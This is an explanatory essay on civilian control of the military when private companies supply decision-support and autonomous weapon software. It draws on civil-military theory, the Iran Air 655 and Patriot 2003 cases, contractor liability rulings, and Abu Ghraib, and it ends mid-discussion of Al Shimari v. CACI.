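# Civilian control of the military when private firms supply autonomous decision systems

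## Civilian control, military professionalism and the private supplier

Civilian control of the military is the rule that elected and appointed public officials, not officers, decide whether a state uses force and for what ends. Democracies need this rule because a military strong enough to defeat a foreign enemy could also turn its weapons on the society that paid for them. Few people expect a coup in long-established democracies. The everyday problem there is that officers know more about war than the officials who command them, and can use that knowledge to steer decisions that belong to those officials.

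In the phrase "civilian control," "civilian" means accountable public authority. A software executive is not in the military, but nobody elected her and no legislature can dismiss her, so transferring a decision from a general to her company does not put it under civilian control.

Companies now build, own, host or update much of the software that armed forces use to sort intelligence, rank targets and plan operations. These suppliers' products fall into two broad kinds. One is the decision-support system, which sorts data, ranks options or recommends targets while a person formally decides. An example is Israel's Gospel, which proposes targets to the officers who approve strikes. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (2025), from the University of Copenhagen's Centre for Military Studies, uses Gospel to show what such software offers an army and how it can go wrong, in particular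 through automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.

The other kind is the autonomous weapon system. The US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since an executive order of September 2025, defines it in Directive 3000.09 as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a person. One of the first attempts to build one was the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, an American project of the 1990s for a munition that would circle over an area and choose its own targets. The Pentagon abandoned it. The term "autonomous decision system" covers decision support as well as weapons, because software that narrows a thousand candidates to ten has made part of the decision before the officer starts.

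### Who holds control in the United States

*To Support and Defend* (War on the Rocks, September 2022), an open letter by eight former secretaries of defense and five former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, describes how civilian control works in the United States. Orders for operations go from the president to the secretary of defense, and then to the combatant commanders, who are in charge of forces in a region or a field such as space. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the country's most senior military adviser, helps pass on orders but is outside the chain of command. Congress declares war, raises the forces and pays for them. The Senate confirms promotions to major and above, and congressional committees can compel officers and officials to testify. Courts can find an order unlawful, and officers must then refuse it. Ultimate control rests with the voters, who elect the president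 and Congress.

The signatories also affirm that civilians have a "right to be wrong". Elected and appointed officials may insist on a policy that turns out to be a mistake, even after being warned, and officers who doubt its wisdom must still carry it out if it is lawful. A supplier with firm views about how its product should be used is likely to come into conflict with this principle.

The president and secretary of defense share civilian control of the military with Congress, so they would hold only part of it even if every general obeyed them. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners* (Blankshain, 2020) quotes the scholar Mackubin Owens's account of this division, in which the president and secretary control the use of force, including strategy and rules of engagement, while Congress controls the size, equipment and organisation of the forces. Software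 fits this division badly because a program that ranks targets is equipment, which Congress pays for, but also carries out part of the strategy, which the president sets. When the Pentagon and a company agree on what the program may do, they can settle questions of both equipment and strategy without any legislator knowing.

The history of the A-10, an ageing ground-attack aircraft, shows what Congress adds to civilian control. *More Is Not Always Better* (Harnly, 2021) traces how the Air Force, under orders to cut its budget in 2013, proposed retiring the whole fleet to save an estimated $4.2 billion by 2019. President Obama backed the plan. Thirty-three members of Congress, most of them with Air Force bases in their states and districts, wrote to oppose it, and Congress then prohibited the retirement by law for eight years. The motives were partly local, and the Air Force may well have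 been right about the aircraft, but Congress was still exercising civilian control, against the wishes of both the president and the service.

Some scholars think that dividing control of the military among several civilian authorities weakens it. Huntington (1956), in *Civilian Control and the Constitution*, argued that the American Constitution, designed for eighteenth-century conditions, obstructs civilian control in the twentieth century. *Civilian Control of the Military* contains a similar complaint, that an assertive Congress dilutes the authority of the executive. The worry is that a service will play one branch off against the other. Auerswald, Saideman and Tierney (2006), in *How to Kill a Military Career*, repeat an example from the political scientist Deborah Avant, in which the US Army, whose budget came from Congress, resisted presidential direction during the Vietnam War that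 would have drawn it away from preparing for war in Europe. Harnly examined three Air Force cases and found that the service did not reliably gain freedom when the civilian authorities disagreed. In any event, the argument for a single authority concerns the military's obedience and does not address how voters can learn what that authority has ordered.

### Huntington's bargain and Janowitz's reply

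Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957), which set the terms for the study of civil-military relations, is about obedience. Huntington treated officers as members of a profession, like doctors, and defined a profession by three characteristics. An officer's expertise is skill in the management of violence. Responsibility is the duty to provide security for the society that depends on that skill. Corporateness is the shared identity of a body that sets its own entrance standards and enforces its own ethic.

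From this Huntington derived objective control, in which civilians decide on policy and leave officers wide autonomy in military matters, and officers in return stay out of politics. An officer corps that concentrates on its profession becomes both better at fighting and less of a political danger. Subjective control, which he rejected, works by making the military share the outlook of a particular civilian group. *Huntington in Canada* (Kasurak, 2020) describes a long Canadian dispute over the two models, in which the armed forces have argued for objective control since 1963 and political leaders have largely ignored them.

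American officers learn Huntington's bargain early in their careers, and the political scientist Risa Brooks, in *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020), thinks it serves them poorly. She opens with the 2009 review of strategy in Afghanistan, in which General Stanley McChrystal pressed for more troops. He later explained that the war was the civilian leaders' responsibility and that he, as a "technician", needed the soldiers to reach his operational objectives. Brooks argues that the bargain teaches commanders to treat the political limits of a war as someone else's responsibility. The historian Richard Kohn objects that it keeps officers out of politics but weakens civilian control over military affairs. Eliot Cohen studied wartime leaders, including Lincoln and Churchill, who intervened in operations and in his view did better for it. Blankshain points out that Cohen chose his cases, so they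 show that intervening can help but not how often it does.

Morris Janowitz, a sociologist, answered Huntington in *The Professional Soldier* (1960). He thought the line between war and peace had blurred, and that in a nuclear age the military should become a constabulary force, always ready to act and "committed to the minimum use of force" (quoted in The Trebuchet's *Panel Remarks*). Its officers would have to understand politics and absorb many of the values of the society they served, whereas Huntington wanted them somewhat isolated from it. Janowitz also noticed that growing dependence on technology narrows the officer's freedom of judgement.

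By the three marks, a supplier looks only partly like a profession. Its engineers have expertise, and they understand the workings of a targeting model far better than the officers who use it. The company sets its own entrance standards and often writes its own code of ethics. But an officer is responsible for the security of one society, while a company's directors answer to its owners and sell to other willing buyers. The supplier also hasn't accepted the bargain Huntington could offer officers, which was autonomy in exchange for political silence. Technology companies lobby and are expected to continue.

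### Feaver: working, shirking and monitoring

Huntington and Janowitz both ultimately rely on officers choosing to submit to civilian control. In *Armed Servants* (2003), Peter Feaver asked what civilians can do if they would rather not rely on that choice. He borrowed the principal-agent model from economics. In this model, a principal delegates work to an agent who knows more about it and may have different aims. The standard example is a car owner who cannot tell what repairs the car needs and a mechanic who profits from recommending expensive ones. *Agency Theory*, an article assessing Feaver's model for African democracies, also uses this example.

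In Feaver's terms, the military is working when it does what civilians want in the way they want it, and shirking when it follows its own preferences. A general who campaigns day and night for a plan the president has rejected is still shirking, as is a staff that exaggerates the cost of a mission to avoid it.

Civilians respond by monitoring. They can limit what they delegate, screen the people they promote, or run "police patrols", meaning regular audits, hearings and mandatory reports. They can also rely on "fire alarms", outsiders such as journalists, think tanks or rival services who speak up when something looks wrong. The strongest measure is to take back the delegated authority. Penalties range from a private rebuke through budget cuts and forced retirement, sometimes at a lower rank, to court martial. Owens, in the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, adds that the more expensive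 monitoring is, the less intrusive it is likely to be.

Economists usually assume that a principal who catches a shirker will punish him. Feaver dropped this assumption because punishing a popular general is politically hard. In *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, Bessner and Lorber (2012) compare two cases in which they consider the insubordination beyond doubt. President Truman fired Douglas MacArthur, who had defied him during the Korean War, while President Clinton kept Colin Powell, who had successfully resisted his plan to let gay people serve openly.

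### A condition for obedience, with numbers

The core of the model fits in one line. Let *g* be what the agent gains by departing from instructions, *p* the chance that the principal finds out, and *F* the penalty if so. Departing brings *g* and costs *p × F* on average. An agent who weighs only these things therefore follows instructions when

*g < p × F*

The numbers below are invented for illustration. The gain from departing is 10 throughout.

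| Situation | Chance of detection | Penalty | Expected penalty | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working oversight | 0.3 | 50 | 15 | Follows |
| Secrecy hides the work | 0.1 | 50 | 5 | Departs |
| Principal has no alternative agent | 0.3 | 20 | 6 | Departs |
| Secrecy and no alternative | 0.1 | 20 | 2 | Departs |

To deter departures, overseers have to catch more than one in five if the penalty is 50, and more than half if it is 20. A penalty of 10 or less does not deter departures even if overseers catch every one.

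Feaver's point about punishment makes the test harder to pass. If the principal acts on only half of what it discovers, the expected penalty in the first row drops from 15 to 7.5, and the agent departs from instructions there too. Professional honour affects the other side of the inequality, because an officer who would be ashamed to disobey gains less by it. If *g* is 4 instead of 10, he follows instructions even at a detection rate of 0.1. Huntington's ethic therefore still has a place in Feaver's model, as one of several influences on the agent.

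Auerswald and colleagues use the two kinds of oversight to explain how secrecy lowers *p* for a supplier. Patrols are thorough but take more resources than alarms, which depend on a third party who can see the violation and is free to report it. Alarms therefore work poorly for a principal who wants secrecy. Classified software, which the supplier may also guard as a trade secret, leaves few such third parties. Technology can also raise *p*. Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, expected better monitoring tools to erode commanders' autonomy and lead them to bargain with the president over resources instead. A program that logs every recommendation could expose a supplier to the same scrutiny if the contract lets officials read the logs and the department employs people who understand them.

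An agent faces a smaller penalty when the state cannot do without it. A company has no rank to lose, so the main threat is the loss of its contracts, and that threat is weaker when the state has no good replacement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* pointed out this problem in early 2026, when the secretary told military contractors to cut commercial ties with the AI company Anthropic at once but gave his own department six months to do the same.

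The inequality leaves out a good deal. A company is not shirking when it keeps to limits it stated openly in a contract, because the government, as principal, agreed to them. Feaver also built his model for agents who accept the principal's right to punish them. Officers in established democracies generally do, but a company may challenge the punishment in court.

### The fourth link in the chain

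Blankshain describes democratic control as nested delegation, in which the public delegates authority to the government and the government delegates the use of force to the military. Private supply adds a link from the military to a company. At every link the agent knows things that the principal does not. These gaps add up, so when an official questions a general about a target list, the general may not be able to explain it either.

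*Epistemic Delegation* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) defines its title term as states' reliance on private systems to produce, organise and interpret the knowledge on which military decisions depend. The term does not imply that companies replace commanders, since a commander can keep every formal power to decide and still depend on a company to identify what needs a decision.

The company also has several principals at once, because civilian officials sign the contract, officers use the product every day, and Congress pays. Auerswald and colleagues studied Wesley Clark, the general who answered to both Washington and NATO in the 1999 Kosovo war. They expected an agent in that position to follow whichever principal had the most control over his job and his powers. By that reasoning, a supplier will attend first to whoever renews the contract. Unlike Clark, it also has shareholders as a principal.

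### The trade-off between competence and control

Much tighter control of suppliers could in theory address these problems, but Johansen and Kruck (2025) argue in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* that it would damage the competence states seek from them. States turn to private experts for their skill, which depends partly on nobody directing their work. Loose control, however, invites shirking, by which Johansen and Kruck mean poor effort, and slippage, in which firms develop or use a technology in ways the state does not want, or let it reach a rival. A government can have a lot of either competence or control but never the maximum of both, so it keeps reforming and is never satisfied.

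In their theory, which way it leans depends on how fast the technology is changing and how strong the competition with rival states is. They test this on one case, American policy towards autonomous weapons from the 1990s to the early 2020s, and find four phases.

| Period | Technological change | Competition with China | Prevailing form of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | Moderate | Moderate | State and firms pool their efforts |
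| 2000s to mid-2010s | Strong | Moderate | Soft regulation, with firms writing many of their own rules |
| Mid to late 2010s | Moderate | Strong | The state builds its own capacity |
| Early 2020s | Strong | Strong | Hard regulation, with binding rules and sanctions |

In the soft period, the Army tried to build Future Combat Systems, a family of networked crewed and uncrewed vehicles, with Boeing as closer to a partner than a contractor. The research organisation RAND found unrealistic requirements and serious management mistakes. Critics also said that Pentagon leaders struggled to oversee a company whose staff outmatched their own, and the Army eventually cancelled the programme. When the Pentagon turned to in-house capacity, it created new bodies such as the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018, but these had unclear mandates and too few experts because the private sector competed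 better for talent.

Johansen and Kruck check whether party politics better explains the record, and it does not seem to. Soft regulation began under George W. Bush and continued through Obama's first term, and the drive for state capacity began under Obama and peaked under Trump. Their measure of technological change is easier to doubt. They classify the later 2010s as a period of moderate change because patent filings levelled off and computing power grew at its usual rate. But DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. The theory rests on four phases in one country, so reclassifying one would weaken it considerably.

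Most of the hard rules in the last phase govern who may buy and sell: export bans on advanced chips, a list of approved drones, and a ban on buying Chinese ones. They give officials little insight into what a supplier's software does during an operation. Johansen and Kruck leave decision-support systems to later research. Their general argument, that the state gives up competence to gain control, seems stronger than their account of why each phase began.

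### Four ways a supplier can affect military action

A supplier can exert influence through how it designs the system, what terms of use it sets, whether it continues service, and what policy advice it gives, without anyone in the company giving an order.

The design of a system shapes decisions before any officer logs in. Engineers choose the categories through which a command platform represents the battlefield (its ontology), the data it draws on and the order in which options appear. Kohn, in a passage that Blankshain quotes, lists the ways officers can get round civilian authority without disobeying, and framing the alternatives comes near the top. Software that shows a commander five options out of fifty frames the alternatives for the commander and for the officials above him, whether or not anyone at the company had a view about the other forty-five. This form of influence is also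 the one outsiders are least likely to detect.

A supplier can openly rule out certain purposes by writing a usage policy into the contract. In a March 2026 comment for the University of Oxford, researchers described such policies as an attempt by companies like Anthropic to set limits where government had no clear framework of its own. Officials know about the restriction from the start, so the argument is over who had the authority to impose it.

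Continued service from the supplier matters more for software than it did for most earlier weapons. An army can keep firing a rifle after its manufacturer has closed, but a program that runs on a company's servers, or needs its updates, can stop working or deteriorate if the company decides to end support. The state's position also weakens over time as its data, training and habits grow around the product until switching would be too expensive, a condition known as lock-in. Officials may then take the possibility of withdrawal into account even if the supplier never withdraws anything.

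Suppliers' influence extends furthest beyond their products when they advise on policy. When the Pentagon set up its Defense Innovation Board in 2016, the first chairman was Eric Schmidt, a former executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The board later drafted its recommendations on the ethical use of AI with experts from OpenAI, Microsoft, Facebook and Google. Self-interested advice is an old problem inside the military too. *Competition and Shirking in the Provision of Defense* (2026) uses an economic analysis of the Joint Chiefs to predict that the Army will recommend artillery and infantry for a target even when a cruise missile would do the job for less. But the Senate confirmed the general who gives that advice, the president can remove him, and Congress can call him back to explain it. The usual safeguards for an executive on an advisory board are disclosure and recusal,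 which work only if officials can tell which advice affects the company's business.

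## SAGE, Aegis and Patriot: command software built by contractors

Suppliers have had influence through design since the first military software. In the 1950s the US Air Force commissioned SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), a network of computer centres that would spot Soviet bombers and direct weapons against them. The computers combined radar reports into one picture of the sky and helped operators judge which aircraft were a threat. According to IBM's own history, SAGE was the largest computer project in the world at the time, with MIT's Lincoln Laboratory managing system integration, IBM developing and building the computers, Burroughs handling communications between the sites, and Western Electric helping with the buildings.

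Nobody was in the business of writing SAGE's software. *AN/FSQ-7*, a book named after the SAGE computer, quotes a member of the project on the search for someone to do it. IBM replied, "No, we sell equipment", and AT&T also declined. In April 1955 a division of RAND began helping with the programming, according to a chronology from MITRE, a company that grew out of the Lincoln Laboratory group. By 1956 the division had more than a thousand people, more than the rest of RAND combined. RAND then split it off as the System Development Corporation, a nonprofit with a $20 million contract to continue the work.

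The Air Force's Air Defense Command wrote the operational plan for the centres with Lincoln Laboratory and issued it in March 1955. But the Air Force did not have the programmers to turn the plan into a working system, and the corporation that programmed the system also trained the crews. Whoever writes such a program has to decide, for example, when two radar returns count as the same aircraft and how far a plane may stray from its expected path before the computer flags it. These are small military decisions, and an operational plan probably leaves many of them to the programmer.

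The Air Force still had strong leverage over this supplier, because the corporation depended on it as its one dominant customer. The Air Force's own position was less flexible. By the time SAGE was fully operational in 1963, missiles had replaced bombers as the main threat, according to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*, yet some sites stayed in service until 1982.

### The last seven minutes of Iran Air 655

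Aegis, the US Navy's system of radar, computers and missiles for defending ships against air attack, also came from a group of private companies. On 3 July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq war, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the Navy's history office, the ship had crossed into Iranian waters against standing orders. At 06:47 GMT, Iran Air 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian military also used.

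The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared tapes from the ship's computers with the crew's testimony.

| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew believed or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 900 feet, 47 nautical miles away, civilian identification code | "Unknown, assumed enemy", the label task-force orders gave to aircraft coming from Iran |
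| 06:50 | About 6,000 feet and climbing, civilian code only | An Iranian F-14 fighter |
| 06:52 | Climbing towards 10,000 feet | Some operators recalled it descending |
| 06:54 | Above 12,000 feet and climbing, 380 knots | About 7,800 feet and descending, 445 knots |

The F-14 label came from one brief reading. An operator selected the airliner on his console as it left the runway, but the device that read identification codes did not follow it. For almost 90 seconds the device stayed pointed at the area around the airfield, where a military aircraft on the ground could have answered with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The operator announced an F-14, and a colleague tagged the aircraft that way on the large screens. One officer called out that it might be a commercial flight. Captain Will Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the aircraft remained labeled an F-14.

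Rogers was watching the gunboats on those large screens, which could not show altitude. Altitude appeared only on small readouts at individual consoles, which he left to his operators. His adviser on air warfare had a readout directly in front of him but did not check it. In the last minute or so, the adviser told Rogers that the aircraft was diving towards the ship and gaining speed. Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05. The missiles hit the airliner 38 seconds later at 13,500 feet, inside its assigned air corridor, and killed all 290 people aboard.

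The reason several trained people believed that a climbing aircraft was descending is still disputed. Fogarty, advised by a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, suggested that stress had led the crew to "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of a situation unconsciously bends new data to fit it. Cox puts more of the blame on the computer. Aegis first gave the airliner track number 4474, then switched to 4131, the number a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was using for the same aircraft. The number 4474 was reassigned to an American jet that was descending over the Gulf of Oman. Cox writes that when Rogers asked about 4474, the answer he got was correct for that jet, not for the airliner.

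Fogarty had ruled out such a mix-up, but his own timeline shows that an operator called up track 4474 for five seconds about two minutes before Rogers fired. At that time, the number belonged to an aircraft flying at 448 knots, almost exactly the speed the crew reported for the airliner, which favours Cox's explanation. If Cox is right, the way the system assigned track numbers contributed to the deaths, as did the crew's state of mind.

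### What the inquiry concluded

Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, that no one in the Navy had been negligent, and that Iran shared responsibility for letting an airliner fly over a battle. He called the performance of Aegis excellent and said it had "functioned as designed". He added that Rogers might not have fired if he had used only the system's own data.

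The senior officers who endorsed the report disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, doubted that it was decisive, because an unidentified aircraft was still approaching the ship and ignoring warnings. Crist censured one person, and the U.S. Department of Defense ordered him to withdraw the censure. Rogers received the Legion of Merit at the end of his tour.

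A system can work as designed and still be badly designed. Crowe wrote that the makers had never advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, but he also wanted the captain's screens to separate crucial information from the rest. Fogarty asked the Navy to consider putting altitude on the large screens and to find a way to make the identification device follow the selected aircraft. Both men were describing features that somebody had chosen or overlooked years earlier, but neither established whether that person was a company engineer or an official who approved the drawings.

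The tapes show both the value and the limits of logs. A Navy laboratory could reconstruct most of the seven minutes to the second, including the more than twenty times a sailor pressed one button while his superior kept failing to enter the required authorisation correctly. But the laboratory could not extract data from the display system, so it could not determine what Rogers and his two closest advisers, who had the authority to fire, had done at their consoles.

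Aegis's reputation also influenced Commander David Carlson, captain of the Sides, who was not using the system. He had concluded from his less advanced radar that the aircraft was probably civilian. But he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture, Cox writes, so he kept his assessment to himself.

### Boyle and the government contractor defence

Six days before Rogers fired, the US Supreme Court decided *Boyle v. United Technologies*, which set the test for when a military supplier is liable for a defective design. A Marine helicopter had crashed into the sea off Virginia, and its co-pilot drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water.

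The Court held that a supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. Lawyers call this the government contractor defence. The Court took its reasoning from the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows people to sue the government for negligence but exempts officials' discretionary choices. Choosing a helicopter's design means weighing safety against cost and combat performance. A jury that made the manufacturer pay for the officials' choice would indirectly overrule it, and the manufacturer would pass the cost back to the government in higher prices.

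Under the opinion, responsibility moves to the government only for features that the government actually considered, a limit that matters a good deal for software. If an official orders stock helicopters by model number, and they happen to have hatches that open outwards, the government has made no choice about hatches, so its approval does not protect the manufacturer on that point.

The defence is also judge-made. The statute's definition of a federal agency expressly excludes contractors, as a paper from the law firm Hogan Lovells points out, but courts extended some of the government's protections to them anyway. Lower courts have since applied *Boyle* to contracts for services as well as goods, according to *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors*, a Congressional Research Service report, though they disagree about how the test works for services. The extension to services became important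 when contractors began to interrogate prisoners and guard convoys.

### Koohi v. United States

Relatives of some of the people killed on Iran Air 655 sued the government and companies involved in building Aegis, including General Electric, RCA and Computer Sciences Corporation. They claimed that the Navy had operated the ship negligently and that design defects in Aegis had contributed to the mistake. A district court dismissed the case, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Koohi v. United States* (1992).

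The judges rejected the government's broadest argument, that courts cannot review military operations. American courts had reviewed wartime seizures before, and deciding a claim for money would not require a judge to direct a war. But the Tort Claims Act exempts the government from claims arising from combatant activities in time of war. The court decided that this exemption covers undeclared wars and applies whether or not the military chose its target wisely, so the families could not sue the government.

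The court held that federal law displaced the claims against the companies, which as private parties could not claim the government's immunity. It reasoned that the combat exception exists partly because nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to people against whom the armed forces direct force in battle. It concluded that neither the Navy nor the makers of its weapons owed the passengers that duty.

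*Koohi* goes further than *Boyle* because it protects a supplier based on where the product was in use, not on whether the government chose the design. The Ninth Circuit cited *Boyle* but did not ask whether the Navy had approved the relevant parts of Aegis, whether the companies had followed the specifications, or whether they had kept quiet about known dangers.

The court gave three reasons for the combat exception, and the first two fit sailors much better than engineers. The first was that Congress did not want people in battle to hesitate for fear of a lawsuit. Engineers have months to design a display, and more caution from them would be welcome. The second was that Americans would not want to punish servicemen for defending their own lives, which the companies were not doing. The third, that war has countless innocent victims and it would be odd to compensate only those harmed by negligence,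 applies to both. There is also a practical argument for protecting the companies, since a supplier that risked a verdict for every battlefield mistake might refuse to build weapons or charge far more for them.

This left the families with no one they could hold liable in court. The government was immune, the companies owed them nothing, and the Navy had disciplined nobody. One judge noted that the United States had paid money to the passengers' estates while taking care not to admit any wrongdoing. The case never went to trial, so no jury decided whether the design of Aegis was defective. Fogarty found that the system had worked as designed, but that does not show whether the design itself was sound.

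### Patriot in 2003

Patriot, the Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles, misidentified targets in a different way. Raytheon is the prime contractor, and the Army receives the software in successive versions. CNAS's *Patriot Wars*, a 2017 report by the psychologist John Hawley, describes Patriot as one of the first American systems to use what is now called lethal autonomy in combat. Patriot has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. Its computers use radar to distinguish aircraft from various kinds of missile and display the results to the operators as icons.

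During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, counts eleven engagements by American Patriot units in the war, so almost one in five was against a friendly aircraft.

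The crews fired mostly because the software had mislabeled the planes. Patriot's mission in that war was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, but it had no assigned role against aircraft. If the software had correctly identified either plane as an aircraft, that plane would not have been among the targets the crews were there to shoot at.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, identified several failures. The system that exchanges coded signals with friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. Batteries had weak links to other radars and even to their own headquarters. The operating protocol was largely automatic, and crews were trained to trust the software, because Patriot's designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks.

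In Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles, so friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. Patriot's two fatal errors amounted to about one in 20,000 sorties, but they made up 18 per cent of all engagements because there were only nine real targets. Against several thousand missiles, the same two errors would have been a tiny share. A supplier can therefore truthfully report a very low error rate without telling a commander how far to trust the next alarm.

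*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reported that the Army's own briefing on the incidents blamed twelve years of training that concentrated on ballistic missiles, while crews lost the skill of tracking everything else in the air. Major General Michael Vane asked Hawley's team how Patriot crews came to show an "absolute trust in automation". The team found that a series of earlier operational tests had revealed that the software misclassified targets. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and the information did not reach the crews' training or procedures. Patriot's culture encouraged "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."

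Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much for the errors, since they largely did what the Army had taught them. He traces the errors to decisions made years before by concept developers, software engineers, commanders, trainers, and the people in government and at the vendor who wrote the procedures. Patriot gradually became more automated over 25 years, and the crew's job changed from operating a weapon to supervising one. The Army did not reorganise training or staffing around this change, and still put inexperienced soldiers in key positions.

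Hawley and the Defense Science Board both recommended giving operators more control. That was sensible for Patriot, whose crews trusted the computer too much. But on the Vincennes a person made every important decision, and the crew would have done better to trust the computer's data, which was right. Leaving the final decision to a human helps only if that person can tell whether the computer is right, and neither Aegis nor Patriot made that easy in the minute or so available.

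### Boyle's test applied to software

*Boyle* applies only if the government made the choice that caused the harm. That is easy enough to check for a hatch, because an official can see from a drawing which way it opens. The rules that led Patriot to label a Tornado as a missile are harder to inspect, and they may have changed between software versions.

A buyer of software usually specifies performance, for example that the system must recognise a certain share of ballistic missiles within a certain time, and leaves the method to the supplier. In the Supreme Court's example, a buyer who orders a helicopter by model number similarly leaves the hatch to the manufacturer. By that reasoning, the software supplier should remain responsible for the method. Performance requirements leave even more unspecified when software learns from data, because its engineers do not write most of the rules themselves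 and have no list of them to submit for approval.

A supplier could reasonably reply that government testers saw the system's errors and accepted it anyway, which looks like a discretionary choice. For Patriot this reply is fairly strong, because the tests had exposed the misclassification. It would also help the supplier meet the third condition, since a company need not warn the government of a danger the government already knows about. But "the government" here means the people who read test reports. The crews who fired did not have the information, and nothing in *Boyle* requires it to reach them.

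Conformity is also hard to apply. If a contract allows one error in 10,000, a system that makes two in 41,000 conforms to it, and both shootdowns fall within the tolerance. An official who signed that contract accepted a risk to friendly aircraft, but he could have understood that risk only if someone had worked out what the error rate would mean when almost no enemy aircraft were flying.

*Boyle*'s logic can hold for software, but only if officials do more than approve a performance target. They would have to know how the system behaves under the conditions in which they plan to use it, record the errors they accepted, and do both again when the supplier changes the software. Otherwise the law treats them as having decided something they never examined.

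In combat, a supplier may not need to make any of these arguments. Where courts follow *Koohi*, people attacked by American forces cannot sue the supplier even if no official ever looked at the feature that failed. Courts disagree about how far the combat exception extends beyond cases like *Koohi*. Congress could narrow the protection, since it rests on judges' reading of the Tort Claims Act.

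## Abu Ghraib and Nisour Square: contractors doing military work

The companies behind Aegis and Patriot supplied weapons that sailors and soldiers fired. In Iraq after 2003, the United States also hired companies whose employees questioned prisoners and guarded diplomats. The abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib and the shooting of civilians in Nisour Square shaped most of the American rules on such work.

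### What the contractors did at Abu Ghraib

In 2003 the US Army held thousands of Iraqis at Abu Ghraib, a prison west of Baghdad. It had too few interrogators, so the government hired some from CACI, a Virginia company, and interpreters from Titan. It hired the interrogators through an existing information technology contract run by an Interior Department office in Arizona. According to *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, CACI worried that many of its recruits were not qualified. *Investigation of Intelligence Activities At Abu Ghraib* (2004), an Army inquiry by Jones and Fay, found that about 35 per cent of the contract interrogators had no formal military training in interrogation.

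Between October and December 2003, military police guarding one cellblock at Abu Ghraib beat prisoners, kept them naked for days, set dogs on them and photographed them in sexual poses. Major General Antonio Taguba found that interrogators had asked the guards to "set physical and mental conditions" for questioning (*Taguba Report*, 2004). One guard, Sergeant Javal Davis, recalled requests such as "Loosen this guy up for us" and praise when prisoners talked. Taguba concluded that Steven Stefanowicz, a CACI interrogator, had allowed or instructed guards to set such conditions and "clearly knew his instructions equated to physical abuse". He also listed Adel Nakhla, a Titan translator, among the suspects. A later Army inquiry implicated two employees of each company, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Army Abu Ghraib Report Faults Military Intelligence*. CACI replied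 that it did not condone illegal behaviour.

### Who directed the interrogators

On paper, the interrogators were in the military chain of command. The Army's order to CACI required them to work under the direction and control of the military intelligence unit. Charts placed them in "Tiger Teams" with soldiers, under a military section leader who reported, through other officers, to Colonel Thomas Pappas of the 205th Military Intelligence Brigade.

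The Fourth Circuit described a "command vacuum" at the prison. Officers did not adequately supervise CACI's staff, some of whom directed military police from a different brigade. Ivan Frederick, one of the guards, testified that interrogators told the guards to strip and "soften up" prisoners before questioning. Davis said he had not reported the abuse because the wing belonged to military intelligence, whose staff appeared to approve of it. A civilian without rank could exercise something close to command because soldiers assumed that somebody had authorised him.

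In another passage of his report, reprinted in the Los Angeles Times' *Excerpts From Prison Inquiry*, Taguba complains that contractors wandered about the detainee area with "too much unsupervised free access". The report lists Torin Nelson, an interrogator who worked for CACI, as a Titan employee. That may be a clerical error, but it suggests how hard it was to keep track of who employed whom.

Taguba recommended that the Army remove several officers from their posts. For Stefanowicz, he could recommend only a reprimand in his employment file, dismissal by CACI and the loss of his security clearance. Courts-martial convicted eleven soldiers and sentenced one of them, Charles Graner, to ten years in prison. Prosecutors did not charge any contractors over Abu Ghraib.

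### Al Shimari v. CACI

Four former prisoners sued CACI in 2008, and three stayed in the case to the end. They argued that CACI was liable for what the guards did because its interrogators had conspired with the guards. They did not allege that CACI's staff had touched them. Titan's corporate successor settled a separate claim by 71 former prisoners for about $5 million.

CACI argued that it shared the government's immunity. The Fourth Circuit said that a contractor must show that the government authorised the specific conduct, which CACI had not tried to do. CACI also argued that courts could not second-guess military decisions, and the judges replied that torture is unlawful no matter who controls the torturer. Its third defence was the "borrowed servant" rule, under which a temporary employer, here the Army, is liable for the acts of workers it controls. The jurors asked whether control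 meant "full control or some control". The trial judge told them to decide whether the Army alone, or both the Army and CACI, had the power to control the interrogation work.

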